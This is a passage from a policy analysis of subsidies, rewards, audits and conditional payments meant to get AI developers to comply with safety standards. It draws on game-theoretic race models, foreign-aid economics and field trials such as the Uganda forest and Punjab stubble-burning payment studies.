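The rewards thus lower the upper threshold from 0.78 to 0.44, but only for rewarders competing against unsafe developers. Any reward that adds more speed than it takes away lowers the threshold to some extent.

Safe developers who give no rewards do better than rewarders. A safe developer that accepts a reward and gives nothing back moves at speed 4, while the rewarder gives up more speed than it has and makes no progress. Safe developers therefore displace rewarders, unsafe developers displace safe ones, and rewarders displace unsafe ones. Rewarders are few at any given time, but they help the population return from unsafe to safe behaviour.

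A government or foundation outside the race would not fall behind by paying for safety, so it could keep paying after a competitor would have had to stop. Several governments could still free-ride on each other's payments, as in the models of international agreements.

Han and colleagues also consider punishment, in which safe developers slow down unsafe ones, perhaps by reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. Punishment can help even if it slows the punisher as much as it slows the target, whereas a reward must speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. In the dilemma region, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards do. The exception is a reward that slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more.

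Punishment can suppress fast development where the risk is low and speed is beneficial, an effect that rewards do not have in the model. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and see a stronger case for sanctions once it is clearly high. Both rewards and sanctions depend on seeing what a rival did in the previous round, which may be difficult in practice.

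Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate the same race on networks of developers in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Unsafe behaviour becomes much less common if a few developers have many competitors and most have few, but arranging the developers on a regular grid makes almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that interventions aimed at a minority of participants could influence all the others. If the best-connected developers are also the leading ones, as seems likely, this is another reason to spend money on leaders.

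### Technology in return for leaving the race

A leader may want to pay a laggard to stop competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, analyses such a bargain between two states. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology.

Each state in the model can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The state that makes this breakthrough benefits in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

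Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between the two states stays constant. If either state breaks the bargain, the race resumes permanently.

The leader secures first place and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. In return, it loses half the value of each discovery it shares, because the two states split the benefit. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets new technology without paying for research.

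Whether both sides accept depends on how far apart they are:

- If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without any payment. Paying it would have no additionality.
- If they are worth more, the laggard would keep researching at any distance. When the leader's main concern is losing, it pays only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. The laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind to doubt that it can win.
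- If they are worth too much, no gap makes the deal acceptable to both.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples of the middle case, the deal works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader prefers not to share.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing in this example from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would no longer offer one because it has too little to lose.

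Sharing technology can sometimes sustain a deal that cash cannot. If the leader pays the laggard cash to pause, the leader continues its own research and the gap grows. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not resume the race even without payment, so the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the gap gets that wide. If the leader expects that, it has reason to stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal can collapse at the start. Shared technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to return to the race.

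Technology has this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far away. In other cases, only a cash deal works. Stafford and Trager also find that sharing technology can work even when one side cannot observe whether the other complies.

Under the bargain, the laggard must give up a whole line of research, which is much more than ordinary safety compliance requires. The bargain also involves only two states. If several followers are close behind, a leader that pays one of them to leave still has to race against the others. Free downloads of capable models would also weaken the leader's offer, as they do for benefit sharing in general.

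### Paying only for safety work

A funder that worries about strengthening its recipients could subsidise safety work alone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells several competing firms access to its model. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the firms money, so each pays for additional safety training, which benefits only that firm. The provider may also pay for safety training, which benefits every firm, because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

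Each firm has a target level of safety beyond which further training would cost more than it saves. If the provider supplies part of that level, the firm supplies only the rest. For example, if the target is 10 units and the provider's work is worth 4 units to the firm, the firm adds 6. If that work becomes worth 7, the firm adds 3, and the total is still 10. The total rises only when the provider's contribution exceeds 10, and the firm then adds nothing.

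The best recipient of a subsidy therefore depends on whether the firms are investing in safety themselves. If they are, a subsidy to the firms raises their target and with it the total. For one plausible value of a parameter in Tsoy's formula, halving the cost of safety training raises the target from 10 to about 14. The provider responds by doing less, but the total still goes up. A modest subsidy to the provider would only save the firms money. If the provider already does so much that the firms do nothing, the subsidy should go to the provider.

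Firms in poorer states mostly use models made elsewhere, so a fund that supports them would probably be subsidising the downstream firms in Tsoy's model. The fund would first need to check that these firms already do some safety work. Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest less than the firms would collectively like to pay for, because each firm negotiates its fee separately. A subsidy to the provider could correct this, and a regulator could recover part of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

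Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the results may not apply to them. The firms in the model care about safety because accidents cost them customers or lead to penalties. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not their customers, and the company responsible might not survive to pay compensation. A target based on the firm's own losses could be far too low, even after a subsidy raised it by 40%. The provider's and the firms' efforts may also be poor substitutes for each other. For example, safety training by a travel agency will not make up for the provider's failure to protect a dangerous model from theft.

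The analysis of regulation assumes that audits and fines perfectly enforce the required level of safety. A subsidy's funder needs information similar to an auditor's, namely how much of the work it pays for improves safety. Tsoy's model allows companies to mix data that makes an AI system more useful into their safety training. In practice, a firm could then charge ordinary product development to the subsidy, and total safety would rise by less than the model predicts.

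### Faster racing in response to better safety research

A funder could also pay for better safety methods and give them to every lab. The labs may then decide it is safe enough to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of this effect in a model of three competing labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs.

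In the baseline, the labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and have a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. Gan then makes safety research more productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe risk if labs keep their pace | Capability research share the labs choose | Catastrophe risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
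| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 100% higher | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Better safety research lowers risk overall, but it also leads labs to race faster, which cancels 26–34% of the reduction. Each lab speeds up because the research makes extra speed less dangerous, while the chance to overtake a rival is as attractive as before.

The real offset could be larger. Gan fixes each lab's safety work at 5% of its computing power, so no lab can respond to better methods by cutting its own safety budget. Tsoy's firms make a similar cut when their provider invests more. In the last row, Gan's labs have also reached the maximum research share the model allows, so they could not have sped up further.

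The absolute levels of risk deserve little weight. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that the numbers are illustrative.

Gan's model also suggests that paying a single lab to slow down would achieve much less than a rule for all three. If one lab almost stops its capability research, its rivals reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slow to the same pace, the risk falls to 6%. Slowing one lab achieves about 27% of that reduction.

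### Where the models agree and why they differ

In every model, part of a subsidy's effect comes from how other developers, or the recipient itself, adjust to it. A funder that audits only its recipient could miss the most important consequence. For example, it might confirm that a small lab spent all its subsidised computing time on safety tests, but not notice that a larger competitor had shortened its own tests.

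The models also give some support for attaching conditions to transfers. The transfer most likely to increase risk is Jensen and colleagues' discount on computing power, which developers receive regardless of how they behave. Han and colleagues' rewards go only to safe developers, Stafford and Trager's technology goes only to a state that stops its research, and Tsoy's subsidy pays only for safety work. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the models differ in many other ways and Jensen and colleagues did not test a conditional discount.

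The models differ on whether speed is dangerous in itself. In Han and colleagues' game, a safe developer is just as safe at speed 4 as at speed 1, so extra speed is a harmless reward. In Jensen and colleagues' model, extra performance makes safety harder to achieve if θ is positive, and in Gan's baseline, faster progress leaves less time for safety research. If these two models are closer to the truth, computing power is a risky way to reward compliance, and money or safety expertise would be better.

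The models also differ in who suffers from a disaster. In Han and colleagues' game, it harms only the reckless winner, and in Tsoy's, it mainly harms the firm that uses the AI model. In both, a developer has its own reasons to be careful, so a fairly small incentive may be enough. In the other three models, a disaster harms every competitor, so each developer ignores part of the harm it might cause.

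Jensen and colleagues often favour widening the gap between leader and laggard, while Stafford and Trager find that a deal can fail if the gap is too wide. These positions seem contradictory, but they involve different payers. Jensen and colleagues' funder is an outsider that wants to prevent a disaster and can keep paying however far behind the laggard falls. Stafford and Trager's payer is the leader, which may lose interest in a deal once it is sure to win. An outside funder might therefore be able to keep a distant laggard out of the race when the leader no longer would.

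None of the five models includes a developer that wants to comply but lacks the money or experts to do so. Developers in these models can buy whatever computing power or safety work they find worthwhile. The models would therefore underestimate the value of a grant to a lab that wants to run tests but cannot afford them.

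## Models of conditional payment when compliance is hard to see

In the opening example, complying cost a small lab 10 and brought it a benefit of 4, so a payment of 6 was enough if the funder could see whether the lab complied. The required payment rises as cheating becomes harder to detect, until the deal is no longer worth making.

### The compliance condition

Let *c* be the lab's cost of complying, *v* its own benefit and *T* the payment. The funder pays *T* unless it catches the lab cheating, which happens with detection probability *q*. A lab that the funder catches also pays a penalty *F*. The lab can do one of three things:

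- stay out of the scheme and get 0
- join and comply, which brings *v* − *c* + *T*
- join and cheat, which brings (1 − *q*)*T* − *qF* on average.

Complying is at least as good as cheating if *v* − *c* + *T* ≥ (1 − *q*)*T* − *qF*, which simplifies to

*q*(*T* + *F*) ≥ *c* − *v*.

The left-hand side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the compliance gap. In addition, an honest lab will join only if *T* ≥ *c* − *v*, since otherwise it does better by staying out.

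With a gap of 6 and no penalty, the payment must be at least 6/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the funder detects cheating. The minimum is 6 if the funder always detects cheating, 12 if it does so half the time, and 30 if it does so one time in five. The lab's compliance is worth 15 to everyone else, so a funder acting for them would pay at most 15, which is enough only if the detection probability is at least 40%. Below 40% there is no deal, even though compliance would bring total benefits of 19 at a cost of 10.

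Better detection reduces the payment the funder must make. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts it from 12 to 8, so the funder could spend up to 4 on the improvement without increasing its total spending.

A penalty also reduces the payment. At *q* = 0.5, a penalty of 6 brings *T* down from 12 to 6, and a larger one cannot reduce it further because the lab would stay out. At *q* = 0.2, bringing *T* down to 6 takes a penalty of 24. A small lab may not have 24 to lose, and a sovereign state can refuse to pay. The funder might instead threaten to withdraw something the recipient already relies on, such as access to rented chips.

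### Rare audits and weak audits

The detection probability can be 0.5 because the funder audits half the labs with a reliable test, or because it audits all of them with a test that misses half the violations, and these two cases call for different contracts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, model AI companies that can produce accurate or false information. A company earns a reward for accuracy only when the regulator is checking. Accuracy spreads if the company's expected market benefit, plus the chance of a check times the sum of the reward and the avoided penalty, exceeds the cost of being accurate. This condition has the same form as the one above, except that unchecked companies get no reward.

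Suppose the funder in the example audits half the labs reliably, pays 12 to each lab that passes, and pays nothing to the rest. A complying lab receives 6 on average, which exactly covers its gap, and a cheating lab receives nothing. The funder spends half as much per lab as it would if it paid 12 to every lab it had not caught cheating. But a lab that is short of money may be unable to risk complying when it has an even chance of receiving nothing.

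The saving disappears if the audits are frequent but weak. A lab that cheats would then pass half the time, so the funder would have to offer 12 to every lab that passes, and every honest lab would collect it.

### False accusations and weak enforcement

An audit can also fail an honest lab. If *q* is 0.5 and the funder wrongly accuses 10% of complying labs, cheating raises the risk of losing the payment by only 40 percentage points. The condition becomes 0.4*T* ≥ 6, so the minimum payment rises from 12 to 15. A stricter test raises it further if false accusations increase by more than detection does. With 80% detection and 50% false accusations, the payment must be at least 20. False accusations also make penalties less attractive, because an honest lab that might have to pay one has less reason to join.

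Now suppose there are no false accusations, but the funder acts on only half of the cheating it detects. A cheating lab's risk of losing the payment falls to 25%, so the funder must offer 24, which is more than the 15 that compliance is worth to others. The effect on the lab is the same whether the funder misses the cheating or sees it and pays anyway.

### Money in advance

An advance that the funder cannot recover, like an unconditional gift, has no effect on the compliance condition. Suppose the funder splits its payment of 12 into 6 now and 6 later, with *q* at 0.5. The expected loss from cheating is then only 3, which is less than the gap of 6, so the lab cheats. To prevent this, the funder would still have to promise 12 for later, in addition to the advance.

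A payment for signing an agreement has the same weakness. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) simulate pairs of firms that can agree to adopt different technologies, though some firms break the agreement. A fund divides a fixed budget between rewarding firms for joining an agreement and rewarding them for keeping it. When one technology was far more profitable than the other, coordination was low and fell further as more of the budget went to rewards for joining. When the profits were closer, coordination stayed high until more than 90% of the budget went to joining. The right split therefore depends on how tempting it is to break the agreement.

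Some recipients cannot comply without an advance. If the lab has no savings and needs all 10 units at the start, a promise of 12 afterwards is useless unless someone will lend against it. The funder could advance 10 and promise another 12 if it finds no cheating, but the total of 22 exceeds what compliance is worth to others.

Payment in stages reduces this cost. Suppose the work has two equal parts, each costing the lab 5 and worth 2 to it, leaving a gap of 3 per part. The funder advances 5 for the first part and checks the work. If it finds no cheating, it advances 5 for the second part, checks again, and makes a final payment of 6. Each check detects cheating half the time.

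A lab that cheats in the second part has a 50% chance of losing the final payment of 6, so its expected loss of 3 just equals the gap. A lab that cheats in the first part has the same chance of losing the rest of the deal, which is worth 8 to it (the final payment of 6 plus its own benefit of 2). That expected loss of 4 exceeds the gap, so the lab complies without a separate reward for the first part. The total payment falls from 22 to 16. With five stages it falls to 12.4, because only the last stage needs a payment after the work is done.

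However, every stage needs another check, and some safety measures cannot be split into stages, since half a security upgrade may protect nothing. If a standard requires a lab to keep a model's weights private, the lab can undo years of compliance in an afternoon by publishing them. A funder would have to keep paying as long as the lab was tempted to publish and publication was dangerous, though perhaps only until the model was obsolete.

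### Why funders pay after a broken promise

A threat to withhold money does little to deter a recipient if the funder would rather not carry it out. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan called one version of this problem the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor that cares about a recipient also hurts itself when it punishes the recipient, so it tends to keep giving.

Kumar (2014), in *Samaritan's Dilemma, Time-Inconsistency and Foreign Aid*, reviews the models economists have built on this idea. In the standard version, the donor announces its policy, the recipient decides how much to contribute itself, and the donor then pays. Withholding the money at that point would only make the recipient poorer, because its choice is already made. The recipient foresees this and contributes less.

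For example, a government might give a poor state money to set up a testing institute, and the state might spend it on something else. The state's hospitals would still be using untested AI systems. If another 10 units would buy safety worth 15 to the donor, the donor would gain by paying again, even if it cared only about its own safety. But a state that expects a second payment has less reason to spend the first one on the institute.

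Kumar separates the Samaritan's dilemma from ordinary fungibility. A recipient may cut its own spending even when aid is fixed, as the poor country did in Lei and colleagues' model. In the Samaritan's dilemma, it cuts its spending further because a larger shortfall attracts more aid. Both sides would be better off if the donor could commit in advance to the amount it ends up giving, since the recipient would then stop distorting its choices to get more.

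A donor that deals with the same recipient repeatedly could punish it now to encourage better behaviour later. Kumar objects that this fails if both sides know when the relationship will end. Punishment has no purpose in the last round, so the recipient has no reason to behave in that round. The threat then fails in the previous round too, and so on back to the start. Development aid is supposed to end when the recipient no longer needs it. Developers keep releasing new models, so safety compliance has no such end, and a threat to stop paying might be more credible.

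Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* applies the same reasoning to aid contracts. If donors pay according to the needs of the poor, governments have little incentive to reduce those needs. Making aid conditional on reform could help in principle, but Svensson describes the contract as not time-consistent, meaning the donor will want to depart from it when it is time to enforce it.

Donors also have bureaucratic reasons to keep paying. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It*, points out that most aid agencies first allocate money to a country and decide later whether to release it, when the money usually has no other use. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, adds that an agency with unspent funds may get a smaller budget the next year, and that staff seldom answer for what their projects achieved. He cites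 research on the Swedish aid agency Sida, where many country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle.

An AI safety fund could easily fall into the same habit. If it has reserved 12 for one lab and the lab cheats, an official who withholds the money has achieved no safety and must explain why the budget was not spent.

### Making the threat credible

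Svensson's remedy is to make recipients compete for a total sum that the donor commits to the group and divides according to relative performance. A fund would reserve 24 for two labs together instead of 12 for each. If one lab cheats and the other complies, the official can give more to the lab that complies and still spend the budget.

Competition also helps the funder interpret poor results. If only one lab misses its target, it may have made too little effort, but if every lab does, the testing software may be faulty or the standard harder to meet than expected. A funder that compares the labs can avoid punishing them for shared bad luck.

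Svensson accepts that recipients might collude and that the agency's own managers might resist a system that reduces their discretion. Recipients would also be unsure of their income, although he argues that comparing them can reduce this uncertainty when the same shocks affect them all. The donor can limit these drawbacks by awarding only part of its money competitively.

Competition for funding also poses a problem for AI safety when the least careful actor determines the outcome. If a fund moves money from a careless lab to a careful one, it may strengthen its threat for next time but leave the more dangerous lab with less money for safety. Competition works better when the outcome depends on total effort, because extra work by the careful lab then makes up for some of the loss. The fund would also need a minimum standard, or it could reward the less negligent of two negligent labs.

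As another solution, Buchanan proposed delegating the decision to an agency that finds it easier to refuse. In Svensson's 2000 model, the poor can indeed benefit if the donor hands its budget to an agency that cares less about poverty. But Hagen (2003), in *Samaritan Agents*, finds that it is sometimes better to choose an agency that cares more. Kumar explains that this can happen when some recipients use money more productively than others. An agency less concerned with poverty would favour the productive recipients and leave the poor elsewhere with very little.

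*Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014) proposes giving the donor itself incentives through policy-dependent transfers. In a safety agreement, a funder might deposit money with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it paid a recipient that had failed an audit. The third party would have to be willing to keep the money, so the credibility problem would shift from the funder to the third party.

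In Kumar's own model, the timing of aid can also help. A poor country that cannot borrow invests more if it gets money early and less if it expects money later. By giving general budget support in both periods, the donor can balance these effects and get the same result as if it could commit itself. This works only if the donor does not also pay for the investment directly, since the country would then leave more of it to the donor. The result gives some support to advances for recipients that want to comply, but the model does not include a recipient that hides what it did.

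Even a credible donor can fail if it pays the wrong people. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* uses a game between donor and recipient to predict that governments will generally break conditions without penalty unless someone compensates those who lose from the conditions or the conditions prove effective. A government that accepts a payment of 12 for enforcing a safety standard may face opposition from local developers who bear the cost and receive none of the money.

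### Threats and misleading indicators

A fund that pays actors to stop dangerous behaviour gives others a reason to start it. A lab that values compliance at 12 and can comply for 10, as in the earlier example, gains 2 by complying without payment. If it announces that it will release its next model untested, and the fund pays it 6 to comply, it gains 8. The lab could spend anything less than 6 on making the threat believable and still come out ahead.

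Kumar describes a model of this problem by Blouin and Pallage (2009), in which corrupt rulers take everything their people earn above subsistence. In the model, food-aid agencies make man-made famine more common because rulers can attract aid by letting people go hungry. Blouin and Pallage propose rewarding rulers who do not starve their people and denying aid to those who do.

The equivalent for AI would be to pay well-behaved labs too. If the lab in the example gets 6 for complying without having made a threat, it has no reason to make one. But the fund would then be paying for compliance it would have got anyway. The fund could instead judge each lab by its conduct before the scheme began. That would save money but would not work for new labs, which have no record.

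Recipients can also improve their score on the measure that triggers payment without improving safety. Suppose real compliance still leaves the lab with a gap of 6, but it can spend 3 on tuning its model to pass the funder's test. If the funder cannot tell the difference, the lab gets *T* − 6 from complying and *T* − 3 from gaming the test. *T* cancels out, as it does with an unconditional gift, so a larger payment does not help. If the funder detects gaming one time in five, a payment of 15 is enough to deter it.

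Svensson cites a World Bank study of poor countries that had to write poverty reduction strategies to qualify for aid. The countries focused more on completing the documents than on governing better. A fund that pays for published safety frameworks could similarly lead recipients to focus more on the documents than on safety. Private tests are harder to game, but a narrow one can still miss the relevant danger.

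### Paying auditors to look

A funder that cannot inspect labs may hire auditors, but their work must justify what they are paid. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a market in which AI companies must use private regulators, which act as auditors. An auditor can invest in good tools and staff, or save the money and be lax. The companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely.

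The government can pay the auditors in two ways. Under a "bounty incentive", it pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant incentive", it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

In Bova and colleagues' main example, being thorough costs an auditor 1 unit, and the payment is 1.2. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. Their formulas give the following average profits for an auditor:

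| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a thorough auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1 however large the bounty is. Auditors then stop looking, and companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough auditor keeps its payment, while the lax one loses it because the companies it oversees are unsafe.

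The vigilant incentive works only if the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is a lax auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. If *p* is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If a lax auditor caught half the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33 times the extra cost, because the lax auditor would sometimes keep its payment by luck.

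The vigilant incentive does not keep every auditor thorough. If companies become safe out of habit, a lax auditor earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2. Auditors then cut their effort, and some companies return to unsafe development. Much higher payments would keep more auditors thorough, but Bova and colleagues warn that this could slow AI development where the risk is low. This concern matters less if accidents harm many people outside the industry.

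Bova and colleagues also warn that an auditor might exaggerate or invent violations to collect a bounty, which would add to the false accusations that make honest compliance less rewarding. A reputation system can have the same effect if auditors win future work mainly by reporting violations. Bova and colleagues also expect companies to pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favourably, which is a reason for the funder, rather than the company, to choose the auditor.

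The main difficulty with the vigilant incentive is that someone has to discover what the auditors missed. The model assumes that the government always does. If it discovered only a share *d* of the failures, a lax auditor would keep its payment the rest of the time, and the payment needed in the example would rise from 1 to 1/*d*, or 5 if the government discovered one failure in five. A funder that hires auditors therefore has the same problem with them as it had with the lab, although rechecking a few audits may be cheaper than inspecting every lab.

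## Experiments on transfers, conditional payments and audits

The compliance condition assumes that recipients work out what they would gain by cheating and believe the funder's promises. Economists have tested such assumptions in laboratories, where students play games for small sums, and in randomised field trials. In a field trial, researchers randomly choose which villages or factories get a payment or an audit, and the rest form a control group. With enough villages or factories, the groups start out similar, so a later difference probably comes from the payment or the audit.

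### Binding offers between two players

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, tested side payments on 144 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do badly if both refuse. One of the three versions had these payoffs, with player 1's first:

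| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 40, 52 | 8, 60 |
| Player 1 refuses | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |

In six of the nine sessions, each player could first make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Suppose player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
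| Player 1 refuses | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Each player now does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, but still does better by refusing if they expect the other to refuse, as in the weakest-link game that Brooks describes. So even an offer of the right size works only if the players have some trust in each other.

The chance to make offers raised the cooperation rate from 16% to 54% in this version, and from 18% to 68% and from 11% to 43% in the other two. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, which Charness and colleagues describe, the rate rose from 26% to 50%. These effects are large, but many players still refused even though offers were binding and nobody could hide a refusal. In about a third of cases, the offers were too low or too lopsided for mutual cooperation to be stable.

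When an offer left a player with nothing to gain or lose by cooperating with a cooperative partner, cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points lower than when both players stood to gain. Charness and colleagues suggest that refusing a minimal offer lets players punish a stingy partner at little loss to themselves. A payment of exactly 6 would leave the small lab in the opening example with nothing to gain or lose, so a funder should probably offer somewhat more.

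Fairness had a less obvious effect. Among offers that could sustain cooperation, both players cooperated most often when the two offers were equal, and least often when the offers widened the gap between the players' final payoffs. But players responded to a narrower gap only when it benefited them, so they don't seem to have given up money for equality.

The players chose the amounts themselves, so these comparisons between offers are weaker evidence than the comparison between sessions with and without offers. Even that comparison uses only one control session for each version of the game. Charness and colleagues also recruited students who had high grades or studied a scientific subject, and these students may be unusually good at working out what to offer.

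The players were unequal in each round, but they switched roles at random, so nobody stayed poor. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a permanently poorer party would respond to an offer from a richer one. With only two players, it could not test for holdout either.

### Rewards and punishments

A funder may also promise a reward without being bound to pay it. In *The Carrot or the Stick*, Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2003) studied a game in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. In some versions, the responder could then pay to increase the proposer's earnings, reduce them, or do either. Participants were told that the sum was $2.40 and that they would never meet the same partner twice.

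The possibility of a reward alone had little effect on how much proposers cooperated. The possibility of punishment had some effect, and the two together had a dramatic one. The compliance condition allows for this, because a reward and a penalty that are each too small to deter cheating can be large enough together.

The weak effect of rewards is not strong evidence against subsidies. A responder who cared only about money would never pay for a reward after the split, and could not build a reputation for generosity among strangers. So proposers had good reason to doubt that a reward would come. The binding offers in Charness and colleagues' experiment removed that doubt.

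Repeated dealings may also make rewards more effective. *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by David Rand and others in which volunteers played many rounds of a public goods game. Rewards and punishments both increased cooperation, but groups that used rewards earned far more. A funder and a lab that expect to deal with each other for years are closer to this case than to a single meeting between strangers.

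### Paying forest owners at the end of the year

Players in a laboratory learn immediately whether their partner cooperated, but a funder in the field has to send someone to check. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) studied a conservation charity's offer to pay forest owners in western Uganda $28 per hectare per year not to clear their trees. Public lotteries selected 60 of 121 villages to receive the offer, and the other 61 were the control group. The study covered 1,099 owners.

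Participants had to enrol all of their primary forest, so they could not be paid for protecting one part while clearing another. The charity made spot checks and paid in cash at the end of each of the programme's two years. A typical participant with two hectares could earn $56 a year, while owners had made an average of $44 from timber products in the year before the trial. The payment covered lost timber income for many, but not all, participants.

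Satellite images taken about a year and a half into the programme showed that tree cover had fallen by 9.1% in the control villages and 4.2% in the treatment villages. Only 32% of the owners had enrolled. The charity's monitors reported that 88% of those who enrolled kept their forest intact.

The programme could halve the loss with so few participants only because it did not mainly attract owners who would have kept their trees anyway. Jayachandran and colleagues calculate that it would have had no effect if the participants had been the 32% of owners least inclined to cut trees. Every payment would still have gone to an owner with an intact forest, so an audit of the participants alone would have found nothing wrong.

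Uganda may have avoided this problem partly by accident. Most owners who stayed out said they had not heard of the programme or did not know what it was about, and some feared a plot to take their land. A fund for AI developers could not rely on this, because the few eligible labs would all know about it, and those that already planned to comply would have the most reason to apply.

Owners might also have moved their tree cutting elsewhere. The satellite images covered whole villages, and Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign of extra cutting on nearby land, in government forests or in control villages near the participating ones. They could not rule out an increase in cutting outside the region, because the area supplies timber and charcoal to national markets.

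The value of the programme depends on what happened after the payments stopped, which the images do not show. If owners gradually caught up on their postponed cutting over four years, the benefits of delaying the carbon emissions were 2.4 times the costs. If they caught up immediately, the benefits were 0.8 times the costs. The value of paying a lab to postpone a release similarly depends on how soon the lab publishes afterwards and what others do in the meantime.

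### Paying farmers partly in advance

Paying people after they complied worked in Uganda but failed in the Indian state of Punjab. Farmers there burn the stalks left by the rice harvest to clear their fields for wheat. The smoke drifts as far as New Delhi, and a ban since 2015 has had little effect. In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2023) tested payments for not burning in a trial with 1,668 farmers in 171 villages during the 2019 season.

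Researchers randomly divided the villages into three groups. Farmers in one group got no offer. In another, they could earn 800 or 1,600 rupees per acre after an inspector confirmed that they had not burned any field. In the third, the total was 800 rupees, but farmers received a quarter or half of it in advance and could keep that part even if they burned. Inspectors could see signs of burning for only a few days, until the farmer tilled the soil, so the farmer had to request the visit.

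| Offer | Villages | Farmers who earned the final payment | Farmers who burned no field, by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | – | about 9% |
| Full payment after inspection | 58 | 8.5% | no detectable change |
| Part of the payment in advance | 62 | 18% | about 8 points more than with no offer |

The standard contract had no additionality. The inspectors correctly found that 8.5% of the farmers had complied, but about as many would have done so without an offer. In the 2025 journal version, Jack and colleagues again report that paying part of the money in advance increased compliance.

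Compliance in Punjab doubled when the funder paid part of the money in advance, which contradicts the simple theory of advance payment. Under the compliance condition, an advance that the funder cannot recover gives no reason to comply. The advance also reduced the conditional part of the payment from 800 rupees per acre to 600 or 400, so compliance should have fallen.

The theory left out distrust of the funder. Suppose a lab has a compliance gap of 6 and is sure to be caught if it cheats. The funder promises 12, but the lab sees only a 40% chance that the money will arrive. The promise is then worth 4.8 to the lab, which is less than the gap, so the lab does not comply. If the funder pays 4 in advance, and this convinces the lab that the other 8 has an 80% chance of arriving, the remaining promise is worth 6.4 and the lab complies.

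Some of the evidence from Punjab supports this explanation. Before the trial, only 13% of the farmers said they entirely trusted the government, and only 7% said they entirely trusted charities and similar organisations. Farmers who were offered an advance were later 7 percentage points more likely to say they had trusted that the rest of the payment would come.

Lack of cash may also have mattered. Farmers who don't burn usually have to rent machinery before they receive any reward. Fewer than half had savings of 5,000 rupees, roughly what a typical farmer would pay to rent a baler. But the advance covered less than half of that rental cost, and it did not work noticeably better for farmers who were especially distrustful or short of money at the start. The trial is therefore good evidence that the advance helped, but not of why.

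The low payment also helps explain why the standard contract failed. The basic payment was 800 rupees per acre, while renting a baler cost around 1,000. But farmers offered 1,600 rupees afterwards complied less often than those offered 800 with an advance, so the low payment may not have been the only obstacle, though the trial was too small to compare these variants reliably.

Advances are wasteful in that roughly three-quarters of the farmers who signed the contract with an advance never earned the second payment. Even so, Jack and colleagues estimate that this contract cost $51 per additional unburned acre, compared with $64 under the standard contract. The $64 figure is very uncertain because the standard contract's effect was indistinguishable from zero.

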